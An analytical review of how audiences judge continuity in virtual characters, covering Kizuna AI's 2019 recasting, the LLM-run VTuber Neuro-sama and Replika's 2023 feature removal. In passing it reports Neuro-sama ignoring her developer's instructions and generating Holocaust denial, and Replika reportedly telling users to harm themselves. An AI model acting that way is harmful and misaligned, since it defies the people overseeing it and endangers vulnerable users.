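Earlier performances limit the owner as well as the new performer. The owner can write any script it likes, but viewers will compare the result with hundreds of old videos, so the vocabulary, gestures and jokes must either stay close to those or change slowly enough that viewers see the character as developing. Fans' drawings and animations create more expectations, which the company never approved. Suan concludes that even Activ8 could not act freely. It had the legal right to add the voices and did so, but it could not make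 the audience accept them as Kizuna AI.

### Corrections, a long pause and a return

Activ8 changed course in stages. From October 2019, Kasuga's version again appeared in clearly new videos, often beside Love-chan and Aipii. Activ8 put a # on Love-chan's head and a * on Aipii's so that viewers could tell the newcomers from the original. Virtual YouTuber Wiki, a fan encyclopedia, dates Love-chan's mark to November. Similar but distinct costumes followed. In spring 2020 the pair moved to a separate channel, and that June Love-chan appeared with an entirely new design. Neo Tokyo 2099 (2020) reported that by August the company had announced Aipii would stop altogether. Ai-Ge continued on Bilibili much as before.

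Kizuna AI Inc.'s *Announcement of the Establishment of Kizuna AI Inc* (24 April 2020) presented a new company, formed out of Activ8, that would manage only this character. The announcement named Kasuga as an adviser and said she had been the voice since autumn 2016. This gave her recognition and perhaps some influence, but the announcement did not say she would own any part of the character.

Suan writes that the anger "effectively died down" after these changes. The rumour continued even after Kasuga had become an adviser. Kizuna AI was still getting so many comments about a changed voice that she made a mock-furious video insisting that there was "no one behind me". She then re-enacted her first self-introduction, and Morrissy praised its "pitch-perfect accuracy".

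On 26 February 2022, after an online concert, Kizuna AI went on indefinite hiatus. Her staff said she needed an update for her future development. Loo reports in *VTuber Kizuna Ai Gets Anime Project & AI Spinoff* that they kept her old videos online and announced #KZN, a singing-voice program with its own name and design, to support her and other creators "while she is asleep". An anime series for the character, *Kizuna no Allele*, followed in 2023.

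She returned exactly three years later, on 26 February 2025, mainly as a singer. Kizuna AI Inc.'s *Notice Regarding KizunaAI’s Resumption of Activities* (2025) credits Kasuga as the voice model. That September she gave two concerts in Tokyo with a live audience. In February 2026 the company changed her looks with a new 3D model by the designer Naoki Saito but kept the original costume design, according to Have Good Holiday's *Kizuna AI Releases New Single "KAMACHO" with Music Video* (2026). On her tenth anniversary she announced another Tokyo concert for 30 June 2027, according to Watagee News' *キズナアイ活動10周年！豊洲PITで11th Birthday Liveを開催* (2026).

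### Did the recasting end her career?

Wei and colleagues claimed in 2025, when Kizuna AI had already returned, that using several performers had largely ended her. Their only cited source for this is a fan's summary from 2019, which cannot explain a pause that began in 2022. The newcomers had been off her channel for almost two years by then.

In her 2025 comeback video, the character explained that she had felt she had reached her limit in connecting with people, according to Anitrendz's *Kizuna AI Makes Her Return After Three-Year Long Hiatus* (2025). A company would be unlikely to use such a video to blame its own past decisions. Her explanation also doesn't rule out an indirect effect, since the dispute could have cost her momentum that she never regained.

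Subscriber numbers offer some support for this. Her main channel reached one million subscribers in March 2018, two million that July, and 2.9 million by January 2021. Growth had slowed a great deal, but the official history gives no figure for spring 2019, so it doesn't show whether the slowdown began before the new voices arrived. She also faced far more competition, and live streaming had become the main activity for VTubers, while her channel had grown on edited videos. The Japan Times (2022) treated the field's continued growth after she stepped back as significant.

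The recasting clearly did damage in 2019 and probably contributed to the decision to give Kizuna AI a company of her own, though Activ8's losses may have mattered as much. No public account shows that the recasting ended the character. Suan's more modest conclusion fits the events better, but he published it before the pause and did not measure how fans felt.

### Can anyone replace a VTuber's performer?

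In late 2019 and spring 2020, when the Kizuna AI affair was still recent, Lu and colleagues asked 21 dedicated Chinese viewers how they would feel if their favourite VTuber's performer were replaced. All of them mentioned cases in which agencies had replaced performers, but most did not think it would matter. One saw a VTuber as the work of a team and thought that casual viewers might not notice the change. Another would keep watching if the new performer was interesting enough. A third compared successive performers to the stages of a person's life.

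These answers are weaker evidence than they appear, because the viewers were mostly young male students predicting how they would react to a loss that had not happened. All 21 also said they would not accept a new performer without first confirming that the company had treated the old one fairly. Lu and colleagues call the viewers' attitude indifference, but it applied only if the company had handled the replacement decently.

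Wei and colleagues cite three later studies against this finding and conclude that the performer is essential to a VTuber's identity. One of these studies, Ahn and colleagues' 2025 case study of the virtual group PLAVE, found that connecting the real performers with their characters can increase fans' engagement. This shows that performers matter to fans, but the study didn't test what happens when a company replaces one.

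Fans do not always follow a performer to a new character. *Understanding the Consequences of VTuber Reincarnation* (2026) finds that performers who return as a new character, as Selen Tatsuki's did, tend to lose viewers and income and to suffer more harassment. Kasuga opened a channel showing her own face around the time of the dispute. Fans supported her, but in Suan's view it was clear that she alone was not Kizuna AI. Audiences seem to be attached to a particular performer in a particular character, and separating the two causes problems whether they keep the performer or the character.

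### Four different complaints

The anger of 2019 combined at least four complaints, and a company would have to answer each of them differently.

Many fans thought Activ8 was being unfair to Kasuga, who had made the character famous but owned none of it. Lu and colleagues describe two cases that suggest how much the fair treatment of performers matters to viewers. Viewers boycotted Game Club Project after its performers complained of abuse and lost their roles, but when a performer in the Chinese group ReVdol resigned for personal reasons, viewers mostly supported her choice. Fans knew less about Kasuga's situation. She posted cryptic messages about stress and frustration, but the public never learned what she was paid or whether she had agreed to the plan.

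Others may simply have thought the new performances were worse. Practice or better casting could fix that, and a talented enough successor might even improve the show. The sexualised videos are a separate problem, because the company could have made the same misjudgement with Kasuga in the role.

Activ8 was open about the new voices and made a ten-part series about them. The complaint about concealment fits what it withheld, which was the performers' names and, for much of the summer, its plans for the original voice. Anonymity is normal for VTubers and many fans defend it, but it kept Kasuga from easily reassuring anyone in her own name. The hidden comments then made an ordinary silence look like a cover-up. An early, plain statement that Kasuga was staying might have prevented much of this.

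Finally, some fans felt that they were no longer getting the same character, a complaint that could persist even if Kasuga were happy and Love-chan were brilliant. Suan reports that people who had paid for events felt short-changed when Love-chan or Aipii performed instead of Ai-chan. The viewer who compared performers to stages of life could accept one performer after another, but the comparison does not fit four performers sharing the name at once. The marks, costumes and separate channel addressed this complaint by letting fans watch Love-chan without having to accept her as Kizuna AI.

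Activ8 and its successor made most of these corrections between October 2019 and June 2020. The corrections overlapped, so it is impossible to tell which one calmed the fans. Kasuga's return to regular videos came first and addressed several complaints, so it may have done more to calm them than the later changes of costume and company.

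## What audiences expect of a character run by a language model

Since December 2022, Neuro-sama has had new avatars, new skills and repeated changes to the software behind her speech, and her audience has kept growing. None of these upgrades took a role away from a human performer, so her viewers have no cause for one of the main complaints of Kizuna AI's fans, that the company was being unfair to the woman who performed the character. Neuro-sama's viewers can judge a new version by whether it is entertaining and still seems like her. They have also invented a good part of her character.

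### How Neuro-sama works

Vedal has published little about her design and has declined on stream to explain her speech model, but the outline is public. A language model writes a reply to a viewer's message or to someone talking on the stream. Text-to-speech software reads the reply aloud in a high-pitched voice while captions show it on screen and the avatar moves along with it. This happens fast enough for something like an ordinary conversation. Vedal chose an animated avatar because software can control a drawn figure much more easily than generate footage of a person.

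Neuro-sama's skill at *osu!* still comes from the older neural network, which Vedal combined with a language model after a friend suggested an AI streamer. Viewers see one character playing and talking, but Vedal can improve her play without changing how she speaks.

Her memory is harder to describe. *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a viewer who paid to ask, "What do you remember about me?" Neuro-sama responded by asking viewers for their birthdays and "remembering" them. Wei and colleagues presume that Vedal stores information about past streams and regular guests for her to use. Media scholar Jessa Lingel goes further in the Annenberg School for Communication's *What Makes an AI Livestreamer Seem Real?*, saying that exchanges with the chat become part of Neuro-sama's "learning dataset". Only training on old conversations would change the model itself,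 and a viewer can't tell from a stream whether training or a stored note caused a new habit.

Most chatbots avoid forbidden topics without saying so, but Neuro-sama's software replaces the offending words with "filtered", so the audience knows that something is missing. Vedal can switch any of the filters off. Nine days after her return in December 2022, she denied the Holocaust on stream. Vedal thought she had been trying to give witty replies to the chat. He tightened the filter, began to select her training data by hand and started moderating the chat, but Twitch still banned the channel for two weeks in January 2023 for "hateful conduct". After the ban, she swore less but was about as strange as before.

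Vedal makes some of his changes to Neuro-sama in front of the audience. On development streams, he debugs her code, discusses new features and takes suggestions from viewers while she comments on his work. Regular viewers therefore often know that a change is coming and who is making it, even though they know little about the system.

By late 2026 Neuro-sama's channel had just over a million followers on Twitch and another 1.13 million on the Chinese site Bilibili. Paid Twitch subscriptions peaked at 343,215 in January 2026, the third-highest total in the site's history. TechRadar's *I’ve spent months tracking AI personalities like Twitch streamer Neuro-sama* called her the most subscribed-to user on Twitch that February. The two rankings can both be right if TechRadar meant current subscriptions rather than the all-time record. The same article warns that interest in AI characters doesn't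 necessarily mean people want them, and a subscription count doesn't show how many subscribers are merely curious.

### A coherent personality and a chaotic one

Ye and colleagues studied devoted fans of Neuro-sama. They collected 334 survey responses, interviewed 12 fans, and compared the chat on eight of her streams with the chat on 14 streams by two human VTubers, Filian and Camila. They advertised the survey through fan groups, social media and personal contacts, and raffled three Neuro-sama plush toys among the respondents, a prize they chose because it would appeal mainly to people who already knew her. More than half of the respondents watched her almost every day. As expected from such a sample, 99 per cent said they liked her.

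Ninety-two per cent of these fans rated the fun of the community's interaction with the AI as important in first attracting them, and 90 per cent said the same of the unpredictable atmosphere. Over 90 per cent found Neuro-sama more unpredictable than human VTubers, yet 83 per cent also thought that her words and actions showed a coherent and distinctive personality. The two answers are compatible because a viewer may be fairly sure that she will be rude to Vedal without knowing what she will say.

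Ye and colleagues' main theoretical claim, which they base on this coherence, is that Neuro-sama's fans have replaced humanness with consistency as the mark of authenticity. Viewers of a human VTuber are always aware of a performer who may get tired, say something out of character or leave. Neuro-sama has no performer behind the avatar. One interviewee described her as "a complete role-play that never breaks character", and others valued knowing that no performer could suddenly disappear or have their identity exposed.

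This is a plausible reading of the interviews, but the survey supports it less than the 83 per cent suggests. The survey measured whether fans saw a coherent personality, not whether they thought coherence made her authentic or would mind if she became less coherent. The argument depends on 12 interviews of 20 to 30 minutes, mostly with male students, and not all the interviewees thought the missing performer was important.

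### An "electronic daughter" whom everyone knows to be software

The survey is stronger evidence that people can become attached to a character while knowing what it is. When fans were asked to describe their relationship with Neuro-sama, 72 per cent chose "a tech project created by a talented developer", 70 per cent chose a virtual friend, and 69 per cent chose a digital daughter in need of care, which the community calls an "electronic daughter". Fans could choose several descriptions, so at least 41 per cent must have chosen both the tech project and the daughter. Far fewer, 45 per cent, chose a program to test and explore.

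Ye and colleagues call the bond with Neuro-sama a "transparent parasocial relationship" because fans always know she is artificial, and that is part of the appeal. Some of the fans they interviewed treated her much as they would a person. One 18-year-old compared her affection for Neuro-sama to liking anime and game characters. More than half of those surveyed felt a little sad for Neuro-sama when she had technical problems.

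Neuro-sama's own lines encourage this. The Express Tribune (2025) reports that on 23 December 2025, during a stream that set a Twitch record for donations, she asked Vedal, "Do you think I'll ever be real?" A language model can produce that question because it suits the conversation, so it isn't evidence that she cares about the answer, but it makes good drama. When Ye and colleagues asked what had turned casual viewers into regular ones, 19 per cent of the answers concerned her thinking and existence, and one fan recalled the streams in which she argued that her emotions were real.

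Ye and colleagues point out that telling such fans that she is an AI would not protect them from becoming too attached, because they already know. They suggest limits on rapid paid messages and help for viewers who seem dependent. However, they did not measure dependence, and it is not unusual for a fan to watch a favourite streamer every day.

### Paying to steer the stream

Fans can influence what Neuro-sama does next by typing in the chat, and paying improves their chances. She received about 41 paid messages an hour in the streams that Ye and colleagues sampled, compared with about 12 for each of the human VTubers. The researchers used a language model to classify each message, based on the minute of video around it, as either a reaction or an attempt to take the stream in a new direction. By this classification, 85 per cent of the paid messages to Neuro-sama were attempts to steer the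 stream, while more than half of those to the human VTubers were reactions, such as wishing Filian luck before a tournament. One of the researchers checked 50 of the classifications and agreed with all of them.

Her free chat followed the same pattern, with questions and commands the largest category at 26 per cent, slightly ahead of the jokes, emotes and general reactions that dominated the other two channels. One viewer asked, "Is Vedal in your basement?"

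Ye and colleagues argue that a fan who pays a human VTuber mostly gets attention, while a fan who pays Neuro-sama gets a chance to make the model do something. They worry that viewers who can't afford to pay will lose their part in the performance, and recommend that developers keep answering some unpaid messages.

The numbers don't prove that her fans are keener to take part. The technology itself may invite more questions, because a chatbot needs something to respond to, while a human can talk for an hour without prompting. The comparison group is also small, with only two human VTubers. One of them, Camila, has recorded songs with both Neuro-sama and Evil Neuro, so some of the same people were probably in both chats.

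Most paid messages can affect only the next few minutes. Fans have had a more lasting influence on the character through the stories they tell about her.

### Traits that fans invented

Wei and colleagues studied what viewers wrote unprompted by researchers. They gathered about 108,000 Reddit posts and comments, most from Neuro-sama's fan forum, and 136,000 comments from her official YouTube channel, covering January 2023 to May 2025. A language model selected the material relevant to each research question, and software sorted it into topics. The researchers then read representative posts and grouped the topics into themes. About 12 per cent of the Reddit material and 15 per cent of the YouTube comments concerned the consistency or evolution of her persona. The percentages below are shares of those subsets.

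Viewers notice when Neuro-sama changes. Posts about how she or Evil Neuro had developed made up 17 per cent on Reddit and 29 per cent on YouTube. One fan asked why Neuro-sama had lately "become more evil than Evil". Only 3 to 4 per cent of posts linked a change of personality to a technical upgrade, and the upgrade was sometimes a new drawing. For one viewer, a new avatar changed her temperament without any change to the language model, because the previous avatar had looked innocent but mischievous, while the new one "feels like she is always frowning".

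Traits that fans had supplied were the largest theme on Reddit, at 31 per cent of posts (16 per cent on YouTube). The best example is Evil Neuro, who appeared on stream less often than her sister, Neuro-sama. Fans explained the schedule as parental neglect and said that being unloved had made her evil. None of this required any change in the AI. Many viewers later felt that Evil got less on a birthday stream than Neuro-sama had. One fan surveyed by Ye and colleagues said that the controversy had made them "a firm member of the swarm", which is the fans' name for themselves.

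Some fan inventions later become official. Evil Neuro started out as a sub-persona of Neuro-sama and became her twin sister, a change that Wei and colleagues attribute partly to the community. They write that popular traits are sometimes programmed into the character. The twin sister is their only example, and they don't trace how Vedal decided on the change, so it is hard to know how often this happens. Vedal, not the fans, decides whether to build a fan theory into the system, but he would find it very hard to make thousands of people forget it.

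Ideas also pass from the character to its fans. The Swarm takes its name from a fantasy on stream about conquering the world with drones. Ye and colleagues attribute the fantasy to Neuro-sama, while Wei and colleagues attribute it to Evil. In either case, a language model generated the line and fans turned it into an identity. One interviewee used it with friends offline, describing himself as a loyal supporter of the Swarm Queen.

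Even Neuro's mistakes can become part of her character. When she ignores Vedal's instructions, fans call it teenage rebellion. They treat her bad arithmetic as a signature, and one wrote that "10 + 9 = 21 is the anti-fake mark of Neuro". A developer would normally fix such an error, but fixing this one might end a running joke that some viewers could value more than a correct answer.

### When a change counts as growth

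The two studies seem to disagree about how much consistency matters. Ye and colleagues treat it as the foundation of fans' trust, and want developers to add long-term memory and firm guardrails so the persona doesn't drift. Wei and colleagues observe that inconsistency can be a serious problem for AI companions but doesn't seem to be one here, because fans reinterpret small lapses as character development.

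Part of the disagreement is about what the word means. The interviewee who praised Neuro-sama for never breaking character meant that no human voice is ever heard from behind the avatar during a performance. A character can meet that standard every evening and still change a great deal over three years. Wei and colleagues are mostly concerned with change over months, and they claim only that fans can absorb minor inconsistencies, not that fans would accept a completely different Neuro-sama.

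Both studies found that some fans wanted her to develop without losing touch with her past. One of Ye and colleagues' interviewees said that "the core Neuro-sama is still there, inside her". Another listed upgrades to her intelligence, personality and voice, and said they made her growth very evident. In the comments, viewers were pleased when she brought up a joke or an event from an earlier stream. These callbacks assure regular viewers that she is still the same character. They accounted for 4 per cent of the relevant posts on Reddit and 12 per cent on YouTube.

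Together, the studies suggest that fans welcome change when they can understand it as the growth of a character they share a history with. Similarly, Yang Hu and Guo Freeman, who analysed online comments about Neuro-sama in 2026, found that many viewers took technical updates for psychological growth.

Wanyan Wu and Jessa Lingel's study *"I am Neuro, who are you?"* (2025) helps explain how an update comes to look like growth. They followed 15 months of Neuro-sama's streams and her official Discord community, combining observation without taking part with textual analysis, according to the abstract reproduced in Lane's *Papers*. They conclude that Neuro-sama, Vedal and the audience together create her authenticity through transparency, emotion and potential.

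Transparency here means that viewers can watch Vedal repair and extend her, and can see her glitches. On one development stream she told him that if he kept ignoring her, she would ignore him too, and the chat asked him to let her talk to them. On another she asked whether he loved her, and the chat urged him to "say it back". Viewers attributed feelings to her and expected Vedal to respect them. Wu and Lingel use "potential" to mean the audience's speculation about what she might become, including debates about rights for AI. An upgrade fits easily into the story viewers already tell about her future.

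The Annenberg School for Communication quotes Wu and Lingel describing authenticity as "continuously evolving and relational" rather than stable. This is harder to reconcile with Ye and colleagues' claim, but doesn't flatly contradict it. Wu and Lingel describe how the audience comes to accept Neuro-sama as real, while Ye and colleagues describe a quality that fans see in her. An audience could keep renegotiating what she is and still insist that she remember what happened last week.

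A simpler explanation for the fans' tolerance is that the upgrades made her better, since she became quicker and learned to do more. None of the studies separates fans' enjoyment of these improvements from the value they place on their history with her. To do that, a researcher would need an upgrade that made her funnier but erased her memories, or one that kept her memories but made her dull.

The evidence also comes almost entirely from people who stayed. Someone who found the new avatar insufferable and stopped watching would be unlikely to fill in a fan survey a year later or keep posting in the fan forum. Language models sorted the comments in both large datasets, and human checks found few errors, but a correct label shows only what a post is about. The share of relevant YouTube comments that discuss her evolution, 29 per cent, doesn't measure how many viewers care about it or whether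 those who do are happy.

The tolerance does not extend to AI streamers in general. In September 2026 N3on, a 22-year-old human streamer, announced his "last stream as a human being" and launched an AI version of himself to run whenever he was offline. *N3on Launches 24/7 AI-Generated Stream of Himself* (Ocho, 2026) reports a growing backlash and accusations that he was a sellout. N3on responded that it wasn't AI, although his announcement had credited GPT-6 Astra. His viewers were used to watching a human and were given an AI substitute, whereas Neuro-sama's viewers had known from the beginning that she was software. Kizuna AI's owner had also presented the character's new voices as growth, but many fans refused to see them that way.

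### If someone else took over from Vedal

Neuro-sama's fans regard her developer, Vedal, as very hard to replace, and they worry about his decisions as well as his wellbeing. Of the posts that Wei and colleagues classed as concerns about him, 32 per cent on Reddit and 41 per cent on YouTube were about his role as the main decision-maker. Some fans feared that he might let her talk about politics. One hoped that she would never "touch the Taiwan things", which could lose her a large audience on Bilibili, where she has more than a million followers. Others thought that his health and state of mind would affect how her personality developed.

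He also plays her father. In a smaller group of posts, 3 per cent on Reddit and 8 per cent on YouTube, users worried that he had become too closely tied to the character for anyone to succeed him. One fan wrote, "I honestly wouldn't watch anymore if Neuro is taken over by someone else." Wei and colleagues compare this to fans' resistance when an agency replaces a human performer.

The comparison is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. The theme covers roughly 600 of 244,000 posts, and most of them may not contain a threat to leave. The one poster who did threaten to leave was predicting a reaction to something that hasn't happened, as were the viewers whom Lu and colleagues asked about a new performer.

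Viewers' comments about AI performers in general also suggest that Vedal is important to the show. Posts doubting that AI could soon replace human performers outnumbered optimistic ones by more than two to one, even though most of the posts came from Neuro-sama fan communities. The most common reason was that humans still made the show work. Vedal sets up the jokes, befriends the other streamers and gives Neuro-sama someone to disobey. She mostly streamed alone in her early months, and viewers increasingly asked for him to join her.

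Neuro-sama can manage without Vedal for an evening. He was absent in early January 2026 when the channel broke its own donation record and gained 126,273 subscriptions in a single run. But Camila was there, urging viewers on with a promise to commission a new avatar for Neuro-sama, so the fans were paying partly for the character's next change of appearance.

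## How users judge whether a changed companion is still the same

In February 2023, Replika companions stopped taking part in sexual conversations, and many users concluded that they were no longer talking to the same companion. Luka, the company behind the app, had not warned them. Researchers have studied this case of identity discontinuity more closely than any other, and it provides most of the evidence on whether letting users return to the old version helps.

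### Italy's order and Luka's response

On 2 February 2023 Garante privacy, Italy's data protection authority, ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy, with immediate effect. The regulator's main concern was children. Luka said that its chatbot Replika was for adults but did not check anyone's age, and Replika could give minors sexual replies. Luka had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*).

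The order applied only to people in Italy, where Luka blocked the app, but Luka also removed erotic role-play for adults everywhere else. The feature had come with a paid subscription, which cost $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life. Roughly half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion. Companions that used to flirt back now answered "let's change the subject", and users did not know why or how long it would last. Some described heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

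Tong (2023), in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, gives an example of the history some users had with a companion. Travis Butterworth, a 47-year-old leatherworker, was lonely at home after temporarily closing his business during the pandemic. He designed an avatar with pink hair and a face tattoo, who named herself Lily Rose. They began as friends, but the relationship quickly became romantic and then sexual, and the love affair lasted three years.

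On 24 March, seven weeks after the removal, Luka allowed people who had signed up before 1 February to return to their original companions. New users did not get erotic role-play. Luka confirmed the cut-off in a letter to the Italian authority a week later, according to Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025).

Garante privacy suspended its block in June 2023 on conditions including an age check at registration, a clearer privacy policy and a way for users to report inappropriate replies. Luka promised that a paid version for Italy would be romantic but not sexual. In May 2025 Garante privacy announced a fine of €5 million. It had found that in February 2023 Luka had no age checks, an inadequate privacy policy and no proper legal basis for using people's data, and that the new age checks were still deficient. It also opened an inquiry into how Luka trains its model. Luka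 has appealed against the fine. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, writes that the app remains banned in Italy, which seems to conflict with the block's suspension in 2023.

Three American advocacy groups have separately complained to the US Federal Trade Commission. Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues report in *I tell him everything that I do* that the groups accuse Replika of deceptive marketing and of exploiting users' emotional dependence. The Italian findings concern privacy and the protection of minors, not the adult subscribers' complaint that Luka had altered their companions overnight.

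### Why a change of personality matters more than a new face

In the 1980s, the philosopher Derek Parfit used thought experiments to ask what makes someone the same person over time. Psychologists later asked ordinary people which changes would make someone a different person. According to De Freitas and colleagues' summary of this research, people look past surface features to deeper traits and give most weight to moral ones. A change in someone's morality or personality disrupts their identity more than a loss of memory or a change in what they want. Families of people with degenerative brain diseases judge in a similar way. A father may seem less like himself to his children if he becomes cruel than if he forgets their names.

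People may judge whether someone is still the same in order to manage their relationships. If you know someone's character, you can predict how they will treat you and decide whether to trust them. De Freitas and colleagues therefore expected users to judge an AI companion mainly by how it behaved towards them. In a supplementary experiment, people thought that removing erotic role-play or making a companion cold disrupted its identity more than removing its facial expressions did.

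This theory fits some reactions to virtual performers. Kizuna AI's new versions had her face and ribbon, but many fans did not accept them. Neuro-sama's new avatars mostly did her no harm. Appearance can still matter when people read a temperament into it, as one Neuro-sama viewer did with an avatar that always seemed to frown.

The theory does not explain the anger at Luka as clearly. The company had also taken away something people had paid for, and customers complain about that even when they have no feelings for the product. De Freitas and colleagues give the familiar example of Coca-Cola replacing its recipe with "New Coke". They designed their studies partly to distinguish mourning for a companion from irritation with a company.

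### How close users feel to a companion

Study 1 was a survey of 101 people from four Reddit forums for Replika users. Participants rated eight relationships, including those with a stranger, a colleague, a close friend, a favourite brand and their Replika. For each, they rated their satisfaction and how far they could count on the other party when things went wrong, and chose one of seven pictures of overlapping circles to show how close they felt. Replika scored higher than all the others except a close family member.

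*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) states in its abstract that users feel closer to Replika than to their "best human friend", but the questionnaire asked about a close friend. The participants were also unusual in feeling about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, and the researchers suggest that they may be more reclusive than most people. The paper also reports that participants in a similar survey of ChatGPT users placed the assistant below every human relationship.

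In Study 2, 120 Replika users imagined that their Replika companion, a pet, a car, a favourite app and several other things had each ceased to exist. They rated their expected disappointment before their expected mourning, so that they would not need to use the mourning questions to express mere annoyance. On a 100-point scale, expected mourning averaged 64.03 for Replika, 74.80 for a pet and 46.56 for a favourite brand. Expected disappointment was almost the same for Replika (74.93) as for a favourite app (75.41). So these users expected losing a companion to be a different kind of loss, not just a bigger inconvenience.

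Replika's chief executive helped the researchers recruit these participants through the company's official forums, where contented customers probably outnumber people who left in anger. The participants' average age was 51.5, compared with 30.8 in Study 1. Both samples show that some users are very attached, but neither shows how common such users are among the millions who have tried the app.

### What users wrote on Reddit

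For Study 3, De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 users wrote on Replika forums in January and February 2023, and used software to classify the mood and main emotion of each. Users wrote 3,072 of the posts before 3 February, when Luka removed the feature, and 9,721 afterwards.

Users wrote about 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day before the removal, and about 141 negative and 60 positive posts a day after it. Because total posting quadrupled, the shares are more informative than the counts. Negative posts rose from about 25 per cent of the total to 38 per cent, and the daily share stayed above its earlier level for nearly a month. There was no such rise at the same time of year in 2022, or after Luka added a feature called "Ask Replika" in June 2023. These comparisons make it fairly safe to attribute the increase to the removal rather than to the season or a general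 dislike of updates.

The software's labels were only roughly accurate. Two of the researchers read 100 of the posts it had labelled as sad and found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness. In 60, the writer was sad about changes to the companion, and in 40 the writer felt that the companion was lost altogether. Posts labelled as joyful also increased, but many were jokes mocking the new Replika, fond memories of the old one or tips for getting round the filter.

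After the removal, posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13 to 0.65 per cent. Their share rose fivefold, but from such a small base that a few more posts in January would have changed the ratio a great deal. Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321, about five times the number that mentioned mental health. Some people were probably in serious distress, but the posts suggest that ordinary consumer anger was far more common on the forums than a mental health crisis.

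Post counts also don't measure how many users felt a certain way. Someone in distress may write ten times, someone else may join the forum only to complain, and users who hardly noticed the change had little reason to write. Henriksen and colleagues later read 111 posts, with more than 4,400 comments, from the largest Replika forum and found that users described unexpected changes as betrayal or abandonment. About half the posts came from a pool of the most popular posts of 2023, which favours strong feelings.

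A revised version of the research appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. It covers 54,861 posts and adds ChatGPT forums around the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. Boles reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 per cent for Replika and from 20 to 33 per cent for ChatGPT. The earlier paper gave the same final figure for Replika but a starting figure about twice as high, so the rise looks about twice as large in the new version. The researchers may have classified the posts differently.

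In the new version, about 20 per cent of the Replika posts that expressed attachment-related loss mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". The much lower figure of 0.65 per cent is a share of all posts after the removal. The 20 per cent describes only people who wrote about a lost relationship, not Replika users in general. Julian De Freitas told Boles that he did not know how far the reactions came from the users themselves, who might have fewer friends offline, and how far from the design of the apps, but he suspected both.

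### Does the option to go back help?

The Reddit posts end in February 2023, before Luka restored the old companions, so they cannot show whether the restoration comforted anyone. De Freitas and colleagues tested this in Study 4 with an imagined update. They recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and kept the 320 who actually used companion apps. Most saw their companion as a friend, and most did not pay for a subscription.

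The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four scenarios. In two, the companion had lost interest in deep conversation and rejected the user's attempts to spend time together. In the other two, it thought and acted as before. One scenario of each kind added that the company would let users return to the original companion. Participants then answered two questions on each of three subjects: mourning, the value of the app, and whether the companion was still the same one. The average mourning scores, on a scale of 100, were as follows.

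| Imagined update | No revert option | Revert option |
|---|---|---|
| Companion becomes cold | 50.61 | 38.96 |
| Companion stays the same | 8.48 | 16.15 |

After a cold update, the option to revert reduced mourning by 11.65 points, but people who had it still mourned more than twice as much as those whose companion had not changed. When nothing had changed, the option increased mourning by 7.67 points. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the offer itself made people suspect a hidden difference.

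A real update is likely to affect people differently, so a company that offers everyone a revert option would help some users and unsettle others. Suppose that a share *p* of users experience the update as coldness, that the rest notice no change, and that both groups react as the participants did. The revert option then lowers average mourning only if

*p* × 11.65 > (1 − *p*) × 7.67,

which means that *p* must be greater than 7.67 / 19.32, or about 40 per cent. If 10 per cent of users found the new version cold, the option would raise average mourning by nearly 6 points. If 70 per cent did, it would lower it by about the same amount.

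This calculation is only an illustration. The two effects are imprecise, and the paper's test statistics imply that the break-even share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 65 per cent. Study 5 also included the same scenario of an unchanged companion without a revert option, and average mourning there was 13.88 instead of 8.48. Because two groups of participants differed by more than 5 points on the same question, a rise of 7.67 looks less reliable.

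Minimising average distress may also be the wrong goal, since mild unease among many users might be acceptable if it spares a few of them serious grief. The unease might also be milder if a company waited to offer the revert option until people had tried the new version. Luka made its offer seven weeks after the removal, to users who already knew what they had lost, whereas the participants in Study 4 learned of the update and the revert option on the same page.

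The experiment assigned scenarios at random, so it shows that a cold update makes people expect to mourn. The explanation is less certain. Participants rated mourning and identity together, so their answers cannot establish that they first decided the companion was gone and then grieved. De Freitas and colleagues had also predicted that a revert option would soften mourning after people had decided that the companion was no longer the same. Instead, the data better fitted an account in which the option made people less likely to decide this at all. They adopted this account after seeing the results, so another experiment would have to confirm it.

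*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on chatbots and relationships, describes an earlier survey of Replika users who had lived through the removal, with similar results. Users who saw more change in their companion's identity also felt more mourning and had worse mental health. However, unhappy users may be quicker to see a changed companion as a stranger.

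The old version of a companion may have had faults that its user did not mind. Scientific American describes users who asked Replika whether they should hurt or kill themselves and were told yes. In 2023 the company posted a safety page saying it had since tuned its models to respond more safely. Restoring an old companion exactly as it was would also restore faults of that kind. No study has examined whether users would accept the old personality with new safety limits as the same companion. The reaction to the 2023 filter suggests that their acceptance would depend heavily on what the limits stopped the companion from saying.

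### Improvements that feel like a loss

In Study 5, De Freitas and colleagues tested whether a companion could seem like a different one even if it had improved. They had 302 users of companion apps each read about one of three imagined updates. In the first, the companion stayed the same. In the second, it became better at understanding emotional expressions and staying on topic. In the third, it could talk to thousands more people and fall in love with many of them, and was currently "deeply in love with over 600 other users". The third update was based on the film *Her*, whose hero makes a similar discovery about his AI companion.

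Participants agreed that both new versions were technically more capable. But the average mourning score was 39.97 for the companion with 600 other lovers, 21.42 for the one with better language skills and 13.88 for the unchanged one. Identity discontinuity scores followed the same order, at 57.24, 45.69 and 18.41.

The main result is less surprising than it sounds because it involved 600 lovers, which most people would call infidelity even if the software improved. The plain improvement in language is more interesting because it made people much more likely to think the companion was no longer the same, but raised mourning by only 7.54 points. Apparently, people can decide that a companion has changed a great deal without grieving much, as long as it treats them at least as well as before.

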